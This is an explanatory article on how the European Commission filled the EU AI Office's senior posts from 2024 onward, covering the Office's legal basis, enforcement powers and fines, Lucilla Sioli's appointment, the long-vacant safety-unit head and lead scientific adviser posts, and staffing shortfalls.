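# Criticism of the EU AI Office's leadership appointments and independence in 2024

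## What the AI Office is and how the Commission fills its senior posts

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that implements the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), and supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. The Commission set up the Office in early 2024, while the Act was still going through its last formal steps, and announced its head and internal structure in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August. During 2024, members of the European Parliament (MEPs), campaigners and think-tank researchers objected to how the Commission was filling the senior posts and asked whether an office inside the Commission could resist pressure from politicians and industry.

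### Legal basis

Despite its name, the AI Office is part of the European Commission and lacks the separate legal identity and management board of an EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency. The Commission created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, which Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, signed and which took effect on 21 February 2024. Article 1 makes the Office part of the administrative structure of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. The preamble places it under DG CONNECT's annual management plan and the Commission's internal processes. A footnote specifies that it is not a "European Office" under the EU's Financial Regulation, a label for administrative structures with specific cross-cutting tasks.

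Under Article 8 of the decision, the Office's permanent officials are DG CONNECT staff who already work on the subject or whom the department redeploys. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme, pays for the other staff and for operations. None of the decision's nine articles mentions a head of the Office, a term of office or a selection procedure, so the Commission's ordinary staffing rules apply.

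The same decision gives the Office two rather different jobs, enforcement and promotion. Its enforcement tasks are to develop tests and benchmarks for general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible infringements and help prepare the Commission's decisions. Under Article 2, the Office is also meant to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness and growth.

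The AI Act, adopted a few months later, kept the Office within the Commission. Article 3(47), which appears in full alongside artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation and supervision of the rules. It also states that references to the AI Office in the Act must be read as references to the Commission. The original version of Article 64, on the European Commission's *Article 64* page, requires the Commission to develop EU expertise in AI through the Office and the member states to make the Office's tasks easier.

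Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. In the full wording on ai-act-law.eu, this requirement is "without prejudice to" the Commission's own powers of organisation. So the Commission has to use the Office, but it remains free to decide how to organise it and who runs it.

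Outside Chapter V, national authorities and the Commission share enforcement, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026) describes as a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Three other bodies assist them: the AI Board of member-state representatives, an advisory forum of stakeholders, and a scientific panel. The academic overview *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* states that the Commission selects up to 60 experts for the panel, based on their expertise and their independence from AI providers. The panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to risks, but does not run the Office.

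In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change Articles 3(47) and 88. It added a paragraph to Article 64 under which the Office is to receive adequate resources for enforcement, and it extended the Office's role in supervising AI systems, meaning the finished products. The Office could already supervise systems whose provider had also made the underlying model. It now has sole competence over most such systems, including those where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group, and over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. In law, the Commission exercises the new enforcement powers, because the 2024 definition still applies. However, the new articles name "the AI Office" as the body that opens investigations,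 inspects business premises and issues fines, which makes the Office look like a stand-alone regulator.

### Powers and fines

The Commission has three main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can request documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, for which the provider must give access, and request corrective measures under Article 93. The most severe measures listed in *Supervision and enforcement* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, are restricting a model's availability and requesting its withdrawal or recall.

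The Commission can back these powers with fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps a fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The breach can be substantive or a refusal to cooperate, such as supplying misleading information or denying access for an evaluation. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

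Summaries of the Act often quote a higher maximum, 7% of turnover or €35 million, which Article 99 sets for the practices banned by Article 5. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance vendor's guide, lists this scale separately from the one for models. Since July 2026, the Office can also apply the Article 99 scale to the AI systems under its sole competence. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot could therefore face the 7% ceiling if the chatbot involved a banned practice, but the ceiling for breaking the rules on models is still 3%.

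The Office had none of these powers in 2024. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the obligations for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 101 did not yet apply. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers of the most advanced models already had to comply during that year, for instance by notifying the Commission of such models and by assessing and reducing systemic risk (large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU).

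The people the Commission appointed in 2024 took over an office that could not fine model providers for another two years. They could influence the groundwork, though, because they had to recruit staff, draft guidelines and organise the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how providers can comply.

### The structure announced in May 2024

The Commission presented the Office's organisation on 29 May 2024, to take effect on 16 June. In *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, Cynthia Kroet of Euronews reported that this came sooner than officials, including Sioli, had suggested. Kroet described the Office as a restructuring of an existing Commission unit, but that unit was in fact a directorate, a larger body made up of several units. Sioli was already director for AI and digital industry. The Office was planned to have 140 staff, but about 80 had yet to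 be recruited when it started.

The new organisation had five units and two advisers. The day after it took effect, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported who had which post:

| Post | Main work | Holder, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the AI Office | Runs the Office | Lucilla Sioli |
| Regulation and Compliance unit | Uniform application of the Act, investigations, sanctions | Kilian Gross |
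| AI Safety unit | Systemic risks of general-purpose models, and ways to reduce them | Vacant |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics unit | Research and development | Cécile Huet |
| AI for Societal Good unit | Uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Martin Bailey |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination unit | EU AI strategy, investment, uptake by business | Małgorzata Nikowska |
| Lead Scientific Adviser | Scientific quality of model evaluations | Vacant |
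| Adviser for International Affairs | Cooperation with partners abroad | Filled, but the bulletin gave no name |

Two of the five units, regulation and safety, work mainly on enforcing the Act. The regulation unit contributes to investigations and sanctions, while the safety unit identifies systemic risks and possible remedies, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The other three units mostly support research, investment and the use of AI.

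Both vacancies were on the technical side of supervision. According to the Commission's press release, reproduced by the Spanish university documentation centre CDE Almería as *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, the head of the Office was to work "under the guidance of" the lead scientific adviser on evaluating models. In June the adviser's post was empty, and the unit that would do the testing had no permanent head. An internal source told Agence Europe not to expect either name before the summer. Each vacancy later drew its own criticism.

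The office's structure has changed little since. In May 2026 the European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed the same two adviser posts and a sixth unit, for AI in health and life science. It put the staff at "more than 125", apparently still fewer than planned two years earlier.

### How the Commission appoints managers

The European Commission counts directors-general, their deputies, directors and principal advisers as senior managers, and heads of unit and ordinary advisers as middle managers. Vacancy notices reflect this division in their grades. The Commission's *Management positions* page lists posts for a director and a principal adviser at grade AD14, and a post for an adviser at AD13. (AD is the EU's career ladder for administrators.) Directors report to their director-general, who reports to the commissioner in charge of the policy area. A director heads the AI Office,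 and most of the people under the director are heads of unit.

The Commission can advertise a vacant management post in two ways. With internal publication, it notifies its own staff, and the candidates come from among them. With external publication, it issues a public vacancy notice, and outsiders can apply too. According to the Commission's vacancy page, officials of the EU institutions fill most management positions, and only some are open to external applicants.

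The Commission fills its most senior posts through a fixed sequence of steps. It described them in 2018, in *European Commission confirms appointment*, when defending the promotion of Martin Selmayr, the head of President Juncker's private office. Candidates go before the Consultative Committee on Appointments, a panel of senior officials, and then have interviews with the commissioner responsible for the department and the commissioner for budget and human resources. The College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership with one member from each EU country, takes the final decision. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, also states that the College decides on senior management appointments in general. Departments normally choose their own middle managers.

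The Commission can also fill a post without a competition, by transferring an official "in the interest of the service" under Article 7 of the Staff Regulations, the law on the EU civil service. The 2018 account lists this as an alternative to the selection procedure. Such transfers give the Commission considerable freedom to place managers it already employs when it reorganises a department.

A senior manager can be either an official or a temporary agent, because the European Commission's *Privacy statement* for senior-management selections cites the rules for both as its legal basis. An official holds a permanent post under the Staff Regulations, usually after passing a competitive examination, and can stay until retirement. A temporary agent works on a contract under the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants. The Commission has advertised externally for temporary agents before, including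 for a head of unit in its human resources department and an adviser in its budget department. An external notice of this kind is the realistic way in for a scientist at a university or an AI company, who cannot apply when a notice goes only to Commission staff.

The European Parliament has no part in any of these procedures. It holds hearings with nominated commissioners and votes on the College as a whole, but it does neither for the officials below them, including the head of the AI Office. It can complain after an appointment has been made. In the Selmayr case, its budgetary control committee requested a study, *Appointment procedures in the EU institutions* (European Parliament, 2019), which started from four instances of maladministration that the Ombudsman had found. When the study came out, Selmayr had been secretary-general for about a year. MEPs can also send the Commission written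 questions, including priority questions, which it is meant to answer faster than ordinary ones. In 2024 they used one to ask about the leadership of the AI Office.

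## The choice of the Office's head and the appointment of Lucilla Sioli

The Commission set up the AI Office in February 2024 without saying who would lead it. In March it told Euronews that it would start looking for a head only once the AI Act had full approval, probably in May. A spokesperson added that "commission procedures will apply" to management posts, as Kroet reported in *Commission to look for head of AI Office only when law is fully approved*. Until then, two policy units in DG CONNECT, A1 and A2, would do the Office's work under their existing managers. The Commission was already hiring more junior staff, with a deadline of 27 March for the first policy and technical jobs.

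Kroet mentioned two rumoured contenders. One was Sioli, who was still director for AI and digital industry. The other was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian MEP from the liberal Renew group and one of the two lawmakers who had led Parliament's work on the Act. Tudorache was not standing in the June election, so he would soon be free to take another job, but he never confirmed that he wanted this one.

### The MEPs' question

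On 11 April three MEPs from different political groups sent the Commission priority question P-001077/2024. They were Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green; Svenja Hahn, a German liberal; and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party.

Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) wrote in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director of the European AI Office* that the director should be an international expert with a proven record and a deep understanding of both AI technology and AI governance. They considered coordination skills essential because the Office would help prepare secondary legislation (the detailed rules that fill in the Act) and deal with academics, civil society and small companies. The MEPs also expected "unprecedented lobbying efforts" and wanted someone who could resist them. The director also had to be a good enough manager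 to attract and keep talented staff.

They then asked the Commission three things:

1. What selection procedure would it use to find the candidate with the best credentials?
2. How would it attract top candidates with international expertise and leadership in AI?
3. Would the candidates be available for public hearings before the European Parliament?

The third request went furthest, since Parliament has no part in such appointments.

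This was a formal parliamentary question. MEPs later wrote letters to the Commission, but those concerned the Code of Practice. In late May the consultancy Publyon told its clients that the Commission's deadline had passed "with no answer". It is unclear whether the Commission replied after that. A later reply could have explained the procedure but not influenced it, because the Commission announced its choice within days.

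### From vacancy to appointment

By mid-May the vacancy itself was drawing press coverage. Digital Watch's summary of that coverage, *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development*, described the Office as understaffed and leaderless two months after Parliament had passed the Act. The Commission had identified 64 deliverables for the Office, and there were concerns about its limited budget, slow hiring and overworked staff. Three MEPs, presumably the same three, were unhappy with the progress and transparency of the recruitment.

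On 16 May the selection was still not going as MEPs wanted, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024). Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT and Sioli's superior, refused to comment on it. A week later eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024), a digest from the German internet industry association, reported that Parliament and the Commission were in dispute over AI supervision and that MEPs were calling for more transparency.

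Officials gave conflicting signals about the timing. Sioli told a business conference on 15 May that an official communication would come "in the next couple of weeks", and that the College of Commissioners had to approve the restructuring. On 23 May, Kroet's *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* reported that EU officials thought the name might not be known until the autumn. By then the Commission had also said that it would start looking for candidates after the Act was published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

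The Commission named Sioli six days later, on 29 May. Member states had given the Act their final approval on 21 May, so the Commission had kept to what it said in March, but the Act was not yet in the Official Journal. *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that it was still unpublished in mid-June. The Commission had therefore chosen a head before the date it had most recently given for starting the search.

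### Sioli's background

Sioli has worked for the Commission since 1997. She holds two doctorates in economics, from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, according to *Lucilla SIOLI Bio*, published by IHI, an EU health research partnership on whose governing board she sits. *EU Opens AI Office to Support Implementation of the AI Act* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin, adds that she was previously a head of unit.

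Her job as director covered much more than AI regulation. According to ISES Global's *Lucilla Sioli*, she was responsible for the EU's strategy for digitising industry and for its policy on AI and semiconductors, including the AI Act and the Chips Act, the EU's law to strengthen its semiconductor industry. Her directorate also supported research in microelectronics, photonics and robotics.

This directorate became the AI Office, as Table.Media reported on 30 May, so Sioli stayed in charge of much of the organisation she already ran. The appointment therefore looks more like a decision to keep the existing director than the outcome of a search.

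### Was a competition possible?

The Commission does not appear to have held an open competition. The announcement came only eight days after the Act's final approval, too soon for a public notice, applications, interviews and a decision by the College. The Commission most likely used its ordinary freedom to keep or transfer its own managers during a reorganisation. If so, the MEPs wrongly assumed there would be a competition when they asked their first two questions, about how to find and attract the best candidates.

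This was probably within the rules, which did not require a competition for the post. The MEPs were really complaining that normal procedures were not good enough for such an important job.

There were also practical reasons to choose Sioli. Her staff had worked on the Act and were already carrying out the Office's tasks. She knew how to get decisions through the Commission, which matters for an office that has to coordinate with other departments and 27 national governments. The Office also faced close deadlines. The bans on certain uses of AI would apply six months after the Act entered into force, and the Code of Practice was due after nine months. An outsider would have had to learn how the Commission works while hiring more than half of the staff.

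The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, though. The Commission opened a competition for a more senior post, its envoy for small and medium-sized enterprises, in late September 2023 and made the appointment about four months later, on 31 January 2024. At that pace, a call issued when the Commission set up the AI Office in late February would have produced a head by the end of June. Even a competition opened after 21 May could have finished around the end of September, about four months before the first bans took effect in February 2025. Sioli could have run the Office in the meantime, much as the existing managers had done since February.

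The Commission waited to fill the post because the law was not final. That was a fair reason, but the Commission still recruited policy and technical staff in the same months. Much of the time pressure in May came from its own decision to start late.

### The missing hearing

Parliament hears candidates for some EU posts, including the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Commission was taking applications for that post the same summer. According to the IAPP column, the Commission draws up a shortlist of at least three people, who then attend a public hearing in Parliament and a closed meeting with the Council. The MEPs were asking for something similar at the AI Office.

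But the two posts differ in law. The Data Protection Supervisor is an independent authority with a five-year mandate and has to supervise the Commission. The head of the AI Office is a director who answers to a director-general. The Commission had no duty to send candidates to Parliament, and it may have worried that other committees would want to question other directors. The request makes more sense as an argument that the Office should have been an authority with its own standing than as a complaint about how the Commission handled this vacancy.

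Parliament had held its last plenary session in April, and the election was on 6–9 June, so a hearing in late May was hardly realistic. If the Commission had waited until after the summer, as its officials had expected, the new Parliament could have invited the candidates.

### Lack of transparency

This objection has the most evidence of any. Before 29 May, the Commission had not announced any candidates or details of the selection, Viola would not discuss it, and the MEPs' question had gone unanswered past its deadline. Anyone following the process also had to reconcile several different timetables.

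Civil society groups also complained, though more mildly. CAIDP Europe, which campaigns on AI policy and fundamental rights, applauded the "timely establishment" of the Office in its statement *EU AI Office* (2024) but regretted "the opacity that has surrounded it". It called the Office a "slight adaptation" of Sioli's old directorate. It requested a real consultation on what each unit would do and asked what role the Commission's justice department, which is responsible for fundamental rights, would have.

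CAIDP Europe did not mention Sioli or ask for a different head, so its criticism is better evidence of frustration with how the Commission set up the Office than of opposition to her. The MEPs asked their question seven weeks before the appointment, so it could not have been a judgement on her either, even if her name was already in the press.

Secrecy about candidates is normal in recruitment, and with good reason, since applicants may not want their employers to know. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. The Commission could have said in April that it planned to keep the current director, or was considering it, without revealing anything about anyone else. MEPs would have disliked the answer, but they would have had seven weeks to contest it.

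### An official or an AI expert

Sioli met some of the MEPs' requirements better than others. She had long experience of AI governance, having run the directorate responsible for AI policy while the EU negotiated the Act, and coordination was a large part of her work. But her training was in economics, and her published biographies mention no technical research in AI. She did not fit the MEPs' description if they meant a director with a scientist's grasp of the technology.

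Other governments had brought in such people for comparable institutions. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* pointed out that the UK had hired a former DeepMind researcher and the US a former OpenAI one. The think tank considered it "highly unlikely" that the EU institutions already employed a highly qualified AI scientist. Part of its argument about the Office's scientific leadership also applies to the head, since good researchers are scarce and a well-known scientist in that post might persuade others to join.

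However, the head of the AI Office also oversees legal compliance, research funding, industrial policy and international relations, and a brilliant researcher could easily be bad at most of this work. It was reasonable to leave the science to the lead scientific adviser, but that post was still vacant.

The Commission is not known to have passed over a scientific candidate. Tudorache, the other candidate named in the press, would have come from outside the Commission, but he was a politician who had negotiated the Act. By mid-June, reports linked him to the Office's safety unit instead. An AI researcher might have applied to an open call, but it is equally possible that none would have wanted a Commission director's job.

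No one could tell from Sioli's CV whether she could resist lobbying. She had spent years both promoting Europe's digital industry and preparing rules for it, and the Office she took over had the same two tasks.

### The Pieper affair

MEPs had more success that spring with another appointment. On 31 January 2024 the College chose Markus Pieper, a German MEP from von der Leyen's own party, as the EU's SME envoy. The new post was graded AD15, one step above the AD14 typical of a director, and the envoy would report directly to von der Leyen.

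In a letter dated 4 April, Transparency International EU (2024) and other campaigners asked the College to rescind Pieper's appointment. Citing press reports, they wrote that he had been on a shortlist of three with Martina Dlabajová, a Czech MEP, and Anna Stellinger, a Swedish business representative. Both women had reportedly scored at least 30% better than he did in the Commission's assessments. The campaigners argued that the choice failed all three of the Commission's principles for senior appointments (merit, gender balance and geographical balance) and that von der Leyen seemed to have favoured an ally. A cross-party group of MEPs had already sent a priority question about the appointment. Parliament then voted to ask the Commission to start again, and Pieper withdrew in mid-April before taking up the job.

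Sioli's appointment drew much milder objections than Pieper's. She was a career official with no known political tie to von der Leyen, and nobody alleged a conflict of interest. Pieper's appointment was also easier to attack because the procedure was more open. The Commission had advertised the post, so critics could point to a shortlist, two rivals and their reported scores. For the AI Office there were no published results to compare, so critics could object to the procedure but could not show that it had produced the wrong person.

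Such objections do not always work even when they allege a conflict of interest. In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. MEPs responded with a priority question asking for the selection procedure and the full conflict-of-interest assessment, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). Transparency International EU's *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI envoy appointment* also listed his board seats at an energy supplier to data centres and an investment fund with digital holdings. Snabe was still in the post on 18 November, when he presented his work to the member states' representatives, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

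### Sioli's position in 2026

Sioli appears to have led the Office ever since, and there are no reports of a successor. She was still in charge in spring 2026, when civil society groups and researchers wrote to her about the AI Act's advisory forum. ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) dates the letter to 29 April. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* reproduces the full text, in which the signatories complain that the call for members had closed in September 2025 and that, seven months later, the Office had announced neither the results nor a first meeting. The forum was running by November 2026.

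In an interview cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Voss, one of the three MEPs behind the 2024 question, also described enforcement of the Act as "not on the level" he would like. He blamed the Commission's working methods, which he considers too slow for AI, rather than the choice of director.

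## The safety unit and the lead scientific adviser: two posts left empty

Sioli started in June 2024 without a head for the AI Safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. According to the job advertisement quoted in Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, the adviser would be responsible for the scientific approach to general-purpose AI in all of the Office's work, particularly testing models with the safety unit.

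The posts matter because assessing systemic risk is largely technical work. Someone has to decide which dangerous abilities to look for, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, then design the tests and judge whether a company's own results are reliable. If the Commission orders a company to change or withdraw a model, it may have to defend that judgement in court. It took a year and a half to fill the first post and more than two years to fill the second.

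### The safety unit: from Tudorache to Delescluse

On 13 June 2024, three days before the new structure took effect, Table.Media (2024) relayed a report by the French news service Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache would head the safety unit. Tudorache had argued strongly for a European AI agency or office while negotiating the Act, so he would have joined a body he had helped create. But on 17 June Agence Europe listed the post as vacant, and he never took it up. Neither he nor the Commission appears to have explained why. He may have turned the job down or been blocked by internal objections, or the report may have been premature.

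No MEP or campaign group seems to have publicly raised the obvious objection to Tudorache's possible appointment, that a lawmaker would be taking a management post under a law he had just negotiated. The report came days after the European election, and the post was soon known to be open, so there was little to campaign against. An appointment would probably have drawn comparisons with the Pieper affair, but Tudorache's would have been easier to defend because he did not belong to von der Leyen's party and few people knew the Act better. His weak point was expertise, because he was a politician and the unit's main job is to test AI models.

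The post then stayed empty until December 2025, when the regulatory news service MLex reported that Matthieu Delescluse had been appointed (Luca Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy, which suggests that the Commission wanted a manager who knew the field's rules more than it wanted a researcher. The unit has technical leadership below him or alongside him. *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, a speaker profile from CPDP, a Brussels data protection conference, describes the biologist, who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, as the Office's "Lead of AI Safety".

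Delescluse had a little over seven months before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### The search for a scientific adviser

The Commission first looked for an adviser among its own staff, as the headline of MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* indicates. On 25 October 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* that the Commission had found nobody suitable among EU civil servants and would consider outsiders. He added that the post had at first been caught up in "internal political dynamics". The Commission does not appear to have commented on these dynamics, and the phrase could mean anything from a dispute between departments to rivalry over a candidate.

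The European Commission's public notice, *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), followed three weeks later. It offered a temporary agent's contract at grade AD13, with applications open from 15 November to 13 December. Dozens of people applied. In May 2025 a senior official at the Office told Kroet that selection was still under way, and in December Bertuzzi reported that the Office still had no adviser.

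The Commission finally named Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser on 31 July 2026, two days before it gained the power to fine model providers. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he works on the verification and control of stochastic systems, which means checking that machines behave as intended even when chance affects what they do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists his doctorate from Berkeley, his research at Stanford and SRI International, and his teaching at TU Delft.

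The job description had changed slightly by then. According to the 2024 advertisement, the adviser would lead the scientific approach, with testing as the main focus. According to the 2026 announcement, Abate "will support" the Office's scientific work, "including innovation and adoption, as well as model testing and evaluation". The difference may only be a press officer's choice of words, but it adds the promotion of AI to a post that the Commission had advertised mainly as a scientific check on models.

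### The argument against an internal hire

While the Commission was still searching internally for a lead scientific adviser, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations argued that it should invite leading scientists from outside to apply. They were more concerned with recruitment than with the adviser's own research, because the adviser would strongly influence hiring. They doubted that an internal candidate would fit, partly because anyone with the right skills could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at an AI company.

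Critics compared the Office with the two government institutes set up to test advanced models. Less than three months after its launch, the UK's institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, sat on its advisory board. The US institute took a similar time to hire Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. Both institutes treated recruitment from the leading companies as a measure of their performance. After more than 100 days, the EU's Office had filled neither of its two scientific posts.

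The comparison is useful but not exact, because the British and American institutes had no law to enforce, whereas the Office's findings could lead to a fine that a company would challenge. An adviser who knows how the Commission builds a case would have some advantage there, although the lawyers in the regulation unit can supply that knowledge. Recruiting from AI companies can also create conflicts of interest for a regulator, since a former employee may hold shares in a company the Office supervises or have to judge former colleagues' work.

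Petropoulos and Reddel were right on the main point, because the internal search found nobody. They also mentioned a suspicion that the Commission's rules made an external search impossible. The November notice disproved this, and the Commission could have published the same notice in June.

Looking for internal candidates first explains only a small part of the delay. That phase ended a little over four months after the Office started. After the deadline for external applications passed, the Commission took another 19 months to announce a name.

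### Why did it take so long?

Pay is the most common explanation. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, found recent job postings at the Office offering $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Top technical staff at AI companies can earn millions. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, said that the Office's salaries would look good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave managers little room to improve an offer. The UK's institute can pay more than normal civil service rates.

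Low pay explains the shortage of engineers better than it explains the missing adviser. The adviser post was at AD13, a senior grade well above what the Office offers most specialists, and it attracted dozens of applicants. Low pay may have kept the best-known candidates away, but the Commission still had a choice. The person it eventually appointed came from a university, and EU salaries are much more competitive with university pay than with industry pay.

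Slow procedures also did some damage. The Office opened its first call for technology specialists in March 2024, and that recruitment was still under way on 12 December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Even by these standards, 19 months is a long time to choose among existing applicants. The Commission may have rejected the whole first group, or its preferred candidate may have declined, but it has not said what happened.

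The third explanation is nationality. The Commission told Kroet that it would prefer a European as adviser. An American scientist judging American AI models would have invited the same dispute the Commission faced in 2023, when it chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as chief economist. That post would have given her a say in penalties for large US technology companies, and critics, including the French president Emmanuel Macron, objected to a candidate from outside the EU. The Commission replied that its rules allow institutions to employ non-EU nationals under certain conditions, but Scott Morton withdrew.

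The Office's staff must normally be EU citizens, though Transformer describes this as a requirement for everyone there. The Scott Morton case shows that exceptions are possible, but the Commission seems to have been reluctant to make another. The Office also faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among its staff. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the pool of European AI talent is "very small" and that many of these experts move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. The UK's institute, by contrast, can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs.

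Abate fits this description quite well. The European Commission's membership list, *AI Scientific Panel*, gives his nationality as Italian, and he was working in Britain. The list still included him in November 2026, three months after his appointment to the Office. The preference for a European therefore narrowed the search but did not make it hopeless. It probably mattered most when combined with pay, because the Commission was looking for a European with rare skills who would accept an official's salary and, in most cases, move to Brussels.

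### Staff numbers

The two vacancies were part of a wider shortage. Axel Voss, one of the MEPs who had asked about the choice of the Office's head, called the Office "massively understaffed" at the end of its first year. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) wanted more than 200 people in the regulation and safety units alone by the end of 2025. He pointed out that the UK's institute already had over 150 staff, although it had no law to implement.

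Later figures mostly come from the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, gave some in reply to a Polish MEP, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites others from an official.

| Date | Whole Office | Staff on enforcing the Act | Source |
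|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 working on the Act | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | No figure | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 34 in regulation, 38 in safety | Soares |

About two years after it started, the Office thus reached the 140 staff it had planned in May 2024. It had told Transformer that it would recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025, which would have brought it to about 160, but it missed that target. The regulation and safety units together had 72 people when enforcement began, roughly a third of the number Voss had wanted seven months earlier.

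Other counts from the same week differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave 71 for the two units combined. Staff turnover could explain such small differences. It may also explain the apparent fall in the safety unit since June, though it is odd for a unit to shrink just before it receives its main powers. Virkkunen said most of its staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

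The Office may gain 38 additional staff, but Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported the expansion for the Associated Press as if the new staff were about to start. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call that closed in September, also makes its posts conditional on the 2027 budget. The Commission expects about 40 contract posts during 2027, mainly in the regulation and safety units. They are open only to EU citizens, on one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to six years at most.

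Even with these posts, the two units would have about 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office's budget is also tight. Transformer, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, compared its €46.5 million with the £100 million the UK's institute started with.

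### What the Office did without them

The Office hired scientists despite the empty posts. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the safety unit's first member, and Simon Möller came from Google. Two recruitment rounds opened in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists, by Transformer's count. This weakens Petropoulos and Reddel's prediction that the Office would struggle to attract talent without a respected scientist at the top. It does not refute the prediction, because a well-known adviser might have drawn more people or kept them longer. At least two staff members left for the UK's institute in 2025.

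The vacancies did not stop the Code of Practice from being finished either. The Commission had appointed thirteen outside experts to work on the Code in September 2024, so it depended less on its own senior scientists. The Code missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, but an official told Kroet that this was because participants had asked for longer consultations. It was in place when the rules for models began to apply that August, and 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed it by mid-September.

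Voss acknowledged that the Office was receiving credit for the Code but said that only a small team was working on it, while other tasks ran late. Companies had waited months for a template to describe their training data, and the Commission opened its consultation on banned uses of AI only three months before the bans applied. These delays have more to do with the number of staff than with the two vacant posts.

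The Commission filled both posts before its enforcement powers began, so the vacancies cannot have caused an investigation to fail. If the vacancies did any harm, it was to the preparations. During the preceding year, the Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them about compliance, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Office had no scientific adviser for any of those talks and no permanent safety head for the first four months.

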